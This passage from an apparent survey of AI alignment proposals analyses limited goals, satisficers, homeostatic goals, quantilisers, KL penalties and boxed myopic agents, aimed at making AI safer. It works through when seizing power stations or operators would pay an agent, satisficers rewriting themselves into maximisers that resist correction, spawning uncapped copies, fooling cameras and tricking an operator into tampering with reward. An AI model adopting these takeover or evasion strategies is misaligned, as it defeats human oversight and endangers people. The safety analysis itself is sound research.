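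Minai's alternative is "bounded alignment", which he models on bounded rationality. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it is not the best possible. He says people should expect no more of an AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. He would teach values from the start of training, in stages that match the agent's growing abilities, as parents do with children. He objects that current methods first train a capable model and then try to teach it to behave well, which may leave harmful tendencies hidden in the model. He also recommends making AI systems more like animals in their structure and drives, so that people can understand them better.

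As with Gumbau Mezquita, part of Minai's conclusion comes from his definition of general intelligence. For Minai, a generally intelligent agent exploits its environment on its own behalf and has drives such as self-preservation. An AI that answers questions in every field but has no drives of its own would not qualify, however useful it was. The waiter example is meant to show that useful agents need such drives. It is more persuasive about flexibility than about self-motivation, because a waiter has to cope with a spilled drink but does not need goals of its own to do so.

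He also infers what an agent will do from what it could do. Creativity makes deception possible, but many creative people are honest. The claim that learning may erode initial values is stronger, because it identifies a process that could lead an agent capable of deception to deceive. How quickly this would happen is an empirical question that the comparison with animals doesn't answer.

The proposed standard may also be too low for AI. Minai expects millions or billions of independent agents. If a billion agents each made 1,000 decisions a day and 99.9999% were acceptable, they would still make a million unacceptable decisions every day. People tolerate occasional bad behaviour in one another partly because a single person can usually do only limited damage. Minai expects AI systems to copy their minds and eventually out-think people, so the comparison with humans becomes less reassuring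 as the systems grow stronger. His argument that alignment can only be partial is therefore also a reason to limit what each agent can do.

### Would selection override any goal?

According to a more radical argument, an AI's initial goals hardly matter in the long run. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, sets out a theory of the same name about machines advanced enough to form an ecosystem that sustains itself without people. In this theory, evolutionary pressure would gradually change such machines in ways that favour their own expansion, until they had made the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The series concludes that nobody can build such a system safely, so nobody should build it at all.

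Instrumental convergence is about what an agent has reason to seek, but this theory does not require any agent to want expansion. Machines copy, repair and replace their parts, and some copies differ from the originals. Variants that get copied more often become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Machines and living things need different conditions, so an environment that suits machines better may kill people.

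*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the argument without taking a position on whether it is true. Commenters on the post consider its premise about control decisive. According to this premise, an AI can try to suppress unwanted variants, but the control needed is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available to any system". The summary argues that control is imperfect because sensors are noisy and take in only part of the world, and every model of the world leaves something out. It does not prove that control must fall short by enough to matter.

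Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose one machine in a million has a fault that makes it copy itself 10% faster than the others in each generation. If nobody intervenes, the faulty machines will outnumber the rest after about 145 generations. Now suppose inspectors find and remove 20% of the faulty machines in each generation. The ratio of faulty machines to sound ones then changes by a factor of

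1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

in each generation, so it shrinks. Even if new faults keep appearing in one machine per million each generation, the ratio settles at about eight in a million. In this example, selection wins only if inspectors catch fewer than about 9% of the faulty machines. So errors can be inevitable without accumulating.

Critics make the same point in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. One points out that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that an AI could keep spare resources for backups and safety. On this view, intelligence makes such protection possible, so a superintelligent AI should find control easier. Another critic suspects that the argument relies on unlimited time, in which every possible failure eventually happens, but its defenders deny this.

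Their main reply is that inspectors will not be looking for some kinds of fault. If inspectors catch none of the machines with a particular fault, a 10% advantage is enough for that fault to spread. Backups work well in aircraft software, they argue, because the code does not constantly change, whereas an AI that keeps learning would alter both itself and the conditions its safeguards were built for. One defender cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight after two earlier crashes had led to closer oversight.

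Such examples show that control sometimes fails, but the theory depends on the much stronger claim that every possible control system must eventually fail. When a commenter asks for the proof, a defender answers that readers would first have to understand the shape of the argument. Until someone publishes a proof that others can check, the claim is a conjecture about how fast harmful variants spread and how fast a control system can find them. The theory does identify a danger that a check of the AI's initial goals would miss. It also suggests a partial remedy, since this kind of selection would have little effect on machines that cannot copy themselves or run their own supply chains.

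Another commenter suggests that an AI that cared about people would shut itself down if it foresaw that it would become dangerous. A defender of the theory replies that the AI might have other goals, or might stop caring about people before it reached that conclusion. Both are possible but not inevitable, so the theory still depends on its premise about control.

### How long could an AI preserve a goal?

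Digital systems have an advantage over living things in preserving information, because they can copy it exactly and compare the copies. Suppose the paperclip agent stores its goal in a file that has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each day. A single copy would last about 2,700 years on average. If the agent keeps three copies, compares them daily and replaces any that disagrees with the other two, the goal is lost only when at least two copies fail on the same day. The daily chance of this is about

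3 × (one in a million)² = 3 in a trillion

which gives an average life of roughly 900 million years. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it leaves out a fire that destroys them all or an attacker who edits all three. Storing them in different places would reduce the first risk but not necessarily the second.

Exact copying preserves the words of a goal but not how the agent interprets them. The stored goal may still be "1,000 paperclips" after the agent has learned to classify staples as paperclips. To preserve the meaning, the agent would also have to preserve the part that recognises paperclips, or check that each new version of that part agrees with the old one. Even if the two versions agreed on a million old photographs, they might disagree about some future object. Defenders of substrate needs convergence similarly accept that error correction works for individual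 bits but doubt that it works for the behaviour of a whole system.

A reflectively stable agent aims for its successors to share its goals, so it has a reason to run such checks, but it may still fail to preserve those goals. Suppose an agent accepts a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so the agent could not approve even a successor that reasoned exactly as it does. It would have to accept a lower standard, such as strong evidence or a proof about the successor's next few actions.

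Goertzel relies on metagoals, higher-level goals that keep a system's aims stable or slow their change. He prefers them to fixing some of the code permanently, because the adaptable parts of an advanced system would often find ways around the fixed code. The system might also persuade or bribe someone to change that code.

To make goals settle down, he uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns the system's current state into its next one. F is a contraction if there is some number c below 1 such that, for any two states x and y,

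distance between F(x) and F(y) ≤ c × distance between x and y

Repeated revision then leads to a single fixed point, a state that F leaves unchanged. Goertzel models the system as a probability distribution over many possible states, but a single number is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose the paperclip agent gives some weight between 0 and 1 to speed, with the rest going to quality, and each revision follows the rule

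new weight = 0.5 × old weight + 0.3

An agent that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching 0.6. Each revision is half the size of the one before, so c is 0.5. The total change cannot exceed the first revision divided by 1 − c, which is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

However, an agent that starts at 0 also ends up at 0.6. The final goal depends on the revision rule, not on the goal the designers put in. A contraction guarantees that the goal will settle, but the designers get the goal they want only if they choose a rule with the right fixed point. They must also ensure that the system's real revisions follow a contraction, and Goertzel's arguments for this are informal. He presents his proofs as sketches and says the problem is not fully solvable in any general and realistic way.

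Moderated change offers weaker protection. If the agent may change its weight by at most 0.01 in each revision, it can still go from optimising only for speed to optimising only for quality in 100 revisions. The limit gives people time to intervene, which helps if they are watching and can still correct the agent.

In Goertzel's most flexible version, the measure of change also evolves. This could undo the protection, because if the agent can revise its definition of "gradual", a later version could adopt a measure by which any change counts as small. Gumbau Mezquita likewise insists that the safety criterion must stay fixed while the system changes, since anything the system did would satisfy a criterion that adapted to its behaviour.

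## Is an agent with a limited goal safe?

Suppose the company manages to keep the paperclip agent's goal exactly as written: 1,000 paperclips by Friday, with no credit for more. The agent then gains nothing by making a million. But it can never be quite certain that it has filled the order, and its goal gives no weight to anything the order leaves out. Whether it is safe depends on how it acts under these two conditions.

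### Making sure of the millionth paperclip

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely sure that it has succeeded. It could make spares if the order were for at least a million, but with an exact target it recounts and inspects the paperclips instead. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the argument for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, includes Bostrom's most extreme case, in which the AI builds a huge computer to help it think of obscure ways it might have failed.

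*Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the same broomstick's behaviour to two separate faults. The first is that its utility function leaves things out. Its owner would subtract 10 for a flooded workshop and a million for a death, but the broomstick counts only whether the cauldron is full. The second is that the broomstick maximises expected utility, so it spends any spare resources on small increases in the probability that the cauldron is full.

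People rarely behave like this, because checking takes time they want for other things. Designers could give the agent a similar reason to stop by deducting from its score for effort. Suppose one count of the paperclips leaves a 1% chance of error, and each further count cuts that chance by a factor of ten. The second count adds 0.009 to the agent's expected score, the third 0.0009 and the fourth 0.00009. If the deduction is 0.0005 per count, the agent stops after the third count.

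### When would seizing control pay?

Recounting is harmless in itself. The worry is that an agent could make it even more certain that the order is filled by taking control of the wire supply, the power station and anyone who might interfere.

Suppose an ordinary production plan fills the order with probability 0.999. Seizing control raises this to 0.99999 if it works. If it fails, the operators switch the agent off and the customer gets nothing. When the attempt has a chance q of working,

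expected utility of seizing control = q × 0.99999

This beats the ordinary plan only if q is above 0.999 / 0.99999, or about 0.99901. The table compares this agent with one that values every paperclip equally and could make a trillion if it took over.

| Plan | Chance of filling the order | Expected paperclips for the unlimited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | 0.999 | about 1,000 |
| Takeover with a 1% chance of working | 0.01 | 10 billion |
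| Takeover with a 99% chance | 0.98999 | 990 billion |
| Takeover with a 99.95% chance | 0.99949 | 999.5 billion |

The unlimited agent accepts all three takeovers, while the agent with the order refuses the first two and accepts the last. A limited goal therefore removes the incentive to attempt takeovers that are unlikely to succeed, but not those that are nearly certain to. It protects people only while they have a realistic chance of stopping the agent.

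The difficulty of the task matters as much as the agent's strength. If the ordinary plan succeeds only 60% of the time because the task is hard, a takeover becomes the better choice for the agent once its chance of working exceeds about 60%. If better cameras raise the ordinary plan's chance of success to 99.9995%, a takeover is never the better choice, even if it is certain to work. Greater intelligence can make a takeover more or less attractive, because it improves both takeovers and ordinary plans.

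The calculation also assumes that a failed takeover ruins the order, which may not be true once the paperclips are made. Suppose they are in the warehouse on Thursday, the agent is 99.9% sure of the count, and switching it off would not remove them. A failed takeover would then leave the probability of success at 0.999, so even an attempt with a 1% chance of working is worth making, because it raises the probability to 0.99901. With a standing order for 1,000 paperclips a week, an agent switched off on Thursday could not fill next week's order, so an attempt would risk many future successes to remove a small doubt about the current one.

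When the ordinary plan succeeds 99.9% of the time, even a takeover that is certain to work adds at most 0.001 to the agent's expected utility, so a penalty of 0.001 for seizing control would remove the incentive. For the harder order, with its 60% chance of success, the penalty would have to be about 0.4. If the goal were unlimited, no fixed penalty would be large enough. Even with a limited goal, the designers would have to define "seizing control" in a way the agent could not evade.

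### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Designers could also make the agent a satisficer, which would accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees the agent will choose a plan that people would find natural.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, made a more specific objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer values paperclips equally and has a target of 9, so it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. He then compares two worlds:

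expected utility if an agent maximises U ≥ expected utility if the same agent satisfices U

The inequality holds because a maximiser always takes the best available decision, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could also get there by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to carry out the plan. This may be easier for an agent that can edit its own code. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have blocked every version of this trick.

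A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer's only acceptable move is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected prize before the toss is then (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. She rewrites herself as a maximiser because she would then turn down the 9, which raises her expected prize to (8 + 10) / 2 = 9.

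Sally needs the rewrite only because she judges one move at a time. An agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could commit to turning down the 9. Armstrong concludes that such an agent would already behave like a maximiser. Another commenter replies that it would do so only when nothing short of maximising meets the target, and would otherwise still choose among the acceptable strategies.

For the paperclip order, ordinary production reaches 0.999, so an agent with a target of 0.95 needs nothing stronger. If the target is 0.9999, the agent must look for a more powerful method, which could be a maximiser. Armstrong's argument is therefore strong when designers ask for more than ordinary methods can deliver, and they can weaken it by asking for less.

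Limiting an agent's goal does not remove the risk that it will rewrite itself as a maximiser, because that rewrite still counts as an acceptable plan. Suppose the agent picks at random among acceptable plans, and one in 1,000 of them involves such a rewrite. The risk is 0.1% on any one order, but the chance of at least one rewrite over 1,000 orders is 63%. The change would probably be permanent, since a maximiser has reason to resist being changed back. Safety therefore depends heavily on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans, which the definition of a satisficer does not specify. Quantilisers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions, are one attempt to specify it.

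Commenters also noticed a weakness in Armstrong's satisficer. It caps the expected number of paperclips, not the number itself, so it would be satisfied with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, which averages 10. An agent that treated any number above 9 as 9 before taking the average would reject this gamble. But if it then maximised that average, the obsessive recounting would return. Avoiding both faults requires a cap on what an outcome can be worth and a probability of success at which the agent stops trying.

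Forbidding the agent to edit its own code does not solve the problem, because it could build a separate maximiser that might keep working after the satisficer had reached its goal. Penalising the agent for effort has the same flaw. The agent could copy its own program, delete the part that penalises effort, and let the copy work nonstop. One remedy is to penalise the agent for everything its helpers do, but it would then have to recognise every program, firm or person acting on its behalf as a helper. Another is to ban it from building "a maximiser or something similar", but Armstrong considers such a ban very tricky to write.

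### Goals for which too much is as bad as too little

Animals offer a different model. A thirsty animal drinks until it has had enough, and going far past that point would harm it. Biologists call this homeostasis: the body keeps temperature, water and other quantities within a healthy range. Roland Pihlakas proposes giving AI systems goals of this kind, with several targets that the agent must balance:

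score = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of target i, and the best possible score is 0. Suppose the paperclip agent has two equally weighted targets, 1,000 paperclips and $200 of spending, and measures each deviation as a percentage. Delivering 990 paperclips on budget scores −1. Delivering exactly 1,000 at 10% over budget scores −100, so the agent accepts the small shortfall. Delivering 2,000 paperclips on budget scores −10,000, the same as delivering none.

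Squaring the deviations discourages extremes. Ten targets missed by 1% each add a total penalty of 10 points, while a single target missed by 10% adds 100. An agent that has nearly met one target therefore gains more by working on one that is further off. Pihlakas would apply the same principle to safety checks, since an agent with an overriding duty to be safe might use all its resources to prove that it was safe.

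The formula does not abolish the wish for certainty. When the agent is unsure of the count, its expected loss on that target is

(target − average estimate)² + variance

If the agent's estimate averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.1%, the variance lowers its score by 0.01 points. Going 0.1% over budget, or 20 cents, lowers the score by the same amount, so the agent would overspend by at most 20 cents to remove the uncertainty.

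This restraint works only if checking uses up something on the agent's list. Taking over a neighbour's computers to recount the stock would use up nothing on the list if neither target covers the neighbour. Pihlakas would add targets for leaving the surroundings unchanged and keeping people's options open. In a similar exchange under Armstrong's post, Armstrong pointed out that an agent with several thresholds is mathematically the same as an agent with one, because designers can combine them into a single score based on whichever target the agent has met least well. A commenter accepted the mathematics but thought the behaviour would differ, because the more things an agent has to keep at an acceptable level, the harder it is to find a plan that wrecks something else people care about.

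Choosing the targets and weights is itself a problem. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer the field, machine learning usually handles several objectives by adding terms to one function and setting their relative weights. The survey describes balancing objectives as a basic ability of all animals and one of the hardest things for AI.

Critics argue that a homeostatic agent will be either dangerous or of little use. If it acts to reduce the chance of ever losing its balance, it has reason to guard its stock for centuries, remove rivals and gather reserves, so it is a maximiser again. If it reacts only after something has gone wrong, it is harmless, but it will not order wire until the wire has run out.

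Defenders answer that an agent may care about its present state, or about the next few days, without caring about the whole future. It may also act on a forecast only when the forecast crosses a threshold. An agent that looks one week ahead would order wire in time for Friday, but it would not spend a month building a fortress round the warehouse, because the benefit would all come after the week ended. The dilemma leaves out agents like these. It does show that safety depends largely on how far ahead the agent looks, and that a homeostatic formula summed over an endless future would lose most of its protection.

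A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post considers an odder failure, by an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the target. Once the agent meets the target, its surest method is to blind itself or switch itself off, because it can then never receive evidence that would lower its expected utility.

### Limits of time, place and effort

In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares defines a task as a goal with bounds on space, time, how far anyone can fulfil it, and the effort it requires. He would want the same bounds on the optimising routines inside the agent. The paperclip order has a clear bound on fulfilment, and the other bounds address different risks.

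A time limit may make an agent with a limited goal safer. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or designing new technology would be irrational for it, because that would delay the milk. But "as soon as possible" sets no deadline. After the delivery, the agent might still be unsure whether it had delivered milk, and use any means to make sure. A goal of delivering the milk within ten minutes is safer, because nothing the agent does after that can change whether it succeeded.

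A deadline also rules out slow plans. Taking over the power station cannot help with an order due on Friday if the takeover would take six months. The faster the agent can act, the less protection this gives. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to prefer fast plans whatever its goal, since a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. An agent that cares about nothing after Friday also has no reason to avoid causing damage that appears on Saturday.

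An agent whose goal is limited to one place may still be unsafe. If the agent values only what is in the company's warehouse, it gains nothing from paperclips elsewhere, and the warehouse can hold only so many. But it then values everything outside the warehouse only as a means. The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares imply that an optimal agent will strip such a region for resources if doing so helps at all. Restricting the goal to the warehouse therefore requires also restricting where the agent can act.

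*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests that short time horizons, goals that need few resources and an aversion to risk would all make large investments less attractive to an agent than simply doing the task. One commenter there proposes capping the total energy used by the agent and everything it controls. The cap would stop the agent from building a giant computer, but the agent could still persuade someone else to build one.

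Another commenter thinks that plain language solves the problem. The order could be "make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world". If an AI cannot understand "without killing people", the commenter argues, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". This is a good reply to anyone who expects a highly intelligent machine to misunderstand ordinary language. Bostrom answers that understanding is not enough, because an AI may know exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote, or whatever goal training happened to produce.

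That last possibility is the main reason why Yudkowsky and Soares are not much reassured by limited goals. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to have many strange preferences, some of which it could never satisfy completely. One such preference is enough to give it a use for unlimited resources. If it had 100 preferences, each with an independent 95% chance of being completely satisfiable, the chance that it could satisfy them all would be about 0.6%. The 95% figure is invented, and training might well produce preferences that share a common limit. But the example shows why it is easier to limit the goal designers write down than to limit everything the agent cares about.

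### Harm from an agent that does its job

An agent can also do serious damage while pursuing a goal that is limited in every respect. A commenter on *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a critique of an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, considers an AI that has to build a stadium and does not care whether it obeys the law. It could threaten the mayor to get a permit, or hire gangs to harass people on the site. The AI may stop for good once the stadium is finished, but by then it would already have hurt people. A cap on the number of stadiums would not have prevented this, but a requirement to obey the law might have.

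A limited agent can still do harm if its user asks for something harmful. A criminal could order 1,000 forged invoices by Friday, and an agent that filled the order, stopped on time and accepted correction from its user would have behaved exactly as its designers intended a limited agent to behave. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length, doubts that villains pose much of a threat on the largest scale, because a would-be mass murderer would need technical genius as well as malice, and would have to recruit accomplices who were all competent, loyal and silent.

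Pinker is right that each requirement makes the plot less likely, but capable AI would relax some of them. If a plot needs ten accomplices and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, it stays secret only 35% of the time. Ten obedient agents carrying out small, limited orders would not reveal the plot, and they would supply some of the expertise the plotters lack. Limiting an agent's goal does not prevent this. Prevention requires limits on which tasks the agent will accept, what it can do, or who may use it.

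Harm can also build up without any malicious actor. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, one side argues that AI will make easily measured goals, such as sales or clicks, easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, such as making customers better off. The other side asks where the pressure towards such goals would come from. The first side replies that firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of goals, and those that pursue measurable ones succeed more often and so control a growing share of resources.

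Even weak pressure can matter. If one group of firms grows by 10% a year and an equally large group by 5%, the faster group holds about 91% of their combined resources after 50 years. This could happen even if every AI system involved had a modest goal and a deadline. Whether people end up worse off depends on how far sales and clicks differ from what they want, and on whether voters, regulators and customers resist during those 50 years.

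## Can the strength of an agent's optimisation be limited?

An order for exactly 1,000 paperclips limits what the agent aims at, but not how hard it searches for a way to make them. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that scores well for the wrong reason, such as fooling the camera or seizing the power station. Some researchers have therefore proposed agents that search less hard, stay close to what people would do, or look only a short way ahead. As with the satisficer, it matters whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the limit.

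### Doing the job and stopping

Yudkowsky calls the general idea mild optimisation. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates it with an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops. It does not pursue tiny gains in its score, so it has no reason to fill galaxies with pink cars to make sure at least one exists.

A satisficer may optimise mildly, but its rule also permits extreme plans. Extra optimisation can enter at many small steps in the agent's reasoning, because a program that ranks candidates can pick the top one as easily as a random good one. Even a thermostat optimises a little, since it pushes a room towards one temperature. A rule against building "another agent" would therefore miss many devices that are not agents but still push the world towards some target.

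Mildness would also make other limits more reliable. An agent that must have little effect on the world may try to force its measured impact to exactly zero, and in doing so find a flaw in the measure. A mild agent would settle for a fairly low impact. But mildness alone is not enough, since a plan that takes little effort can still be disastrous. Arbital recommends combining mildness with a small, achievable goal and a penalty for impact.

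The main difficulty is that an agent that limits only its own effort could, like the satisficer, pass the task to a maximiser. Arbital's answer is to also count the optimisation done by anything the agent creates. An agent with mildness setting θ could then build another agent with the same setting, but not a stronger one. Nobody has shown how to measure optimisation in this way, so mild optimisation describes what designers want but does not yet give them a method for achieving it.

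### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser is a more exact proposal, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a trusted distribution, a set of actions with a probability for each. The probabilities might reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The agent then follows three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability.
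3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the best action in the distribution every time.

Discarding everything outside the top fraction multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, apart from an adjustment at the boundary. No action's probability can rise by more than that, so for any harm that the utility function leaves out,

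expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

Suppose one trusted plan in 100,000 is catastrophic, and nobody knows which ones are. For each value of q, the table shows the highest possible risk of catastrophe and the chosen plan's average score, in standard deviations above the trusted average. The score column assumes that the plans' scores follow a normal distribution.

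| q | Highest possible risk of catastrophe | Average score of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.00001 | certain | 4.5 |

The possible risk rises tenfold with each row after the first, but the gain in score shrinks from 1.8 to 0.5. At q = 0.00001 the guarantee no longer limits the risk, because every plan in the top fraction could be catastrophic.

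These are worst cases. If high-scoring plans are no more likely than others to be catastrophic, the risk stays at one in 100,000 for every q. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected any particular apple.

A company could get almost the same protection by drawing 100 plans from the trusted distribution and using the best. The agent can choose a catastrophic plan only if at least one of the 100 is catastrophic, and the chance of that is at most 100 in 100,000, or one in 1,000.

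Taylor also proved that quantilisation is the best possible method for designers who know only the average harm of the trusted actions. An adversary who decides which actions are harmful, but has to respect that average, does the most damage by putting all the harm on the action whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor. A maximiser is especially vulnerable because it always takes one plan. If the trusted distribution gives that plan a probability of one in a million, its hidden harm could be a million times the average. To limit the damage, designers must cap the factor. Under a cap of 1/q, an agent gets the highest score by raising the probabilities of the best actions by that factor and dropping the rest, which is what a quantiliser does.

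### When the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this argument applies. He divides an action's true value into an explicit score and a hidden part that the designers left out. He assumes that the hidden loss averages at most k over the human demonstrations, since good teachers may forget to mention a mistake but do not keep making it. If the hidden part is never positive,

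true value of the quantiliser ≥ its explicit score − k/q

Suppose the hidden losses in human plans average $5. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 could then have an average hidden loss of up to $50, so it has a better guarantee than plain imitation only if its explicit score is more than $45 higher.

The guarantee disappears if hidden effects can also be hugely good. One human plan in 100,000 might cause a hidden loss of $1 million, and another, equally common, a hidden gain of $1 million. These effects cancel out, so human plans look harmless on average, but the quantiliser might discard the good plan and keep the bad one. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. When hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee. Quantilisers therefore suit problems where a plan's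 score may be far too high but not far too low.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish quickly. In another, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward instead of travelling. In the third, a pinball game, a program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that maximised these scores exploited the flaw every time and did badly at the real task.

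The quantilisers learned from the best recordings of people playing, chosen from between 380 and 3,835, and they beat the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the robot task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. In these experiments, most of the protection came from copying people, and selecting among their actions added little. Only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee.

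### Where does the trusted distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* leaves this question open. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but it contains few actions far beyond human ability. If only one human plan in a billion would produce a revolutionary factory, the agent would need a q of about one in a billion to find it. The guarantee would then be worthless unless catastrophic plans were much rarer than that. Arbital raises a similar worry about the long run. If a very good future is improbable as things stand, a quantiliser would tend to aim for something less good.

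A generative model trained to predict human text can easily supply human-like plans. Adam Jermyn, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), doubts that quantilising such a model is worthwhile. Picking the best of 100 samples provides only log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection, and each further bit requires twice as many samples. He expects that developers would gain more from a bigger model and longer training. The model may also produce text like that of a deceptive agent, in which case its distribution cannot be trusted. A commenter replies that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. That defence limits quantilisers to tasks that people can already nearly do.

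Long tasks also weaken the guarantee. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each step 1% of the time, so a person causes the disaster one time in a million. If the agent quantilises every step separately with q = 0.1, the probability of each step can rise to 10%, and the probability of the disaster to one in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the probability of each step can rise to 100%, which would make the disaster certain.

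Designers can avoid this by quantilising the whole sequence at once. With q = 0.1, the risk of the three-step disaster stays at or below one in 100,000. But the agent then only picks from the top tenth of the ways a human might perform a whole month of work, which may be too little improvement to justify building it.

A quantiliser has some protection against rewriting itself as a maximiser. A satisficer accepts that plan as readily as any other that reaches its target, but a quantiliser rarely chooses it if it is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. If people would build a maximiser one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. But this protection depends on whom the agent imitates. Engineers at an AI company routinely start programs that maximise something. If they would do so 1% of the time, the same quantiliser might do it every time.

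LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers who fine-tune language models commonly use a looser limit of the same kind. They reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

objective = expected reward − β × KL divergence from the trusted policy

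The divergence is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of log(new probability / old probability). A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This technique is called KL regularisation.

A quantiliser caps how much it can raise the probability of any action above that under the trusted policy, whereas KL regularisation penalises the average increase. The difference matters for rare actions. Suppose the trusted policy would fool the camera one time in a trillion, and the trick earns a reward of a million. Raising the trick's probability to one in 1,000 adds about 1,000 to the expected reward but only about 0.02 to the KL divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could not raise that probability above one in ten billion.

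This can cause the failure that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the errors on increasingly rare outputs grow faster than the KL penalty for reaching them, so a tiny probability of those outputs can produce an enormous average reward. For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true utility as developers loosen the penalty. But both results concern average utility, and a developer may still be unwilling to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of an action that the trusted policy would almost never take.

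Another weakness is that the trusted policy is usually a learned imitation of people, not the people themselves. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argued in 2024 that this makes the KL limit unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has little evidence of what a person would do, so it gives some probability to many actions. Suppose a person would take some harmful action one time in a trillion, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. Committing to that action adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the measured KL divergence, when it should have added about 27.6. An agent under this limit therefore has a reason to seek out unfamiliar situations, where almost any action adds little to the divergence. Cohen and his co-authors accept that today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as their theory describes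 it. Quantilisers that rely on an imitator have the same problem, since with q = 0.01 an action that the imitator gives a probability of 1% can become certain.

KL regularisation also gives little protection against self-modification. The penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not on its consequences. An agent that routinely writes software could start a maximiser with a few lines of ordinary-looking code and incur almost no penalty. Developers also apply the penalty during training, and a model that has learned to earn high reward under it need not stay close to the trusted policy afterwards.

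### Agents that care only about the current episode

Designers can instead leave the agent's optimisation at full strength and shorten the period it covers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximise only the reward from the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining rewards are 0.

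BoMAI cannot affect anything outside the room while the door is shut, and by the time the operator leaves, it has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise. A plan to take over a power station would therefore earn it no reward. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence, since any power the agent seeks lies within the room.

The argument has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how the world works and could come to believe, wrongly, that its reward is whatever number the computer finally stores in memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the false belief fits all of the agent's experience as well as the true one does.

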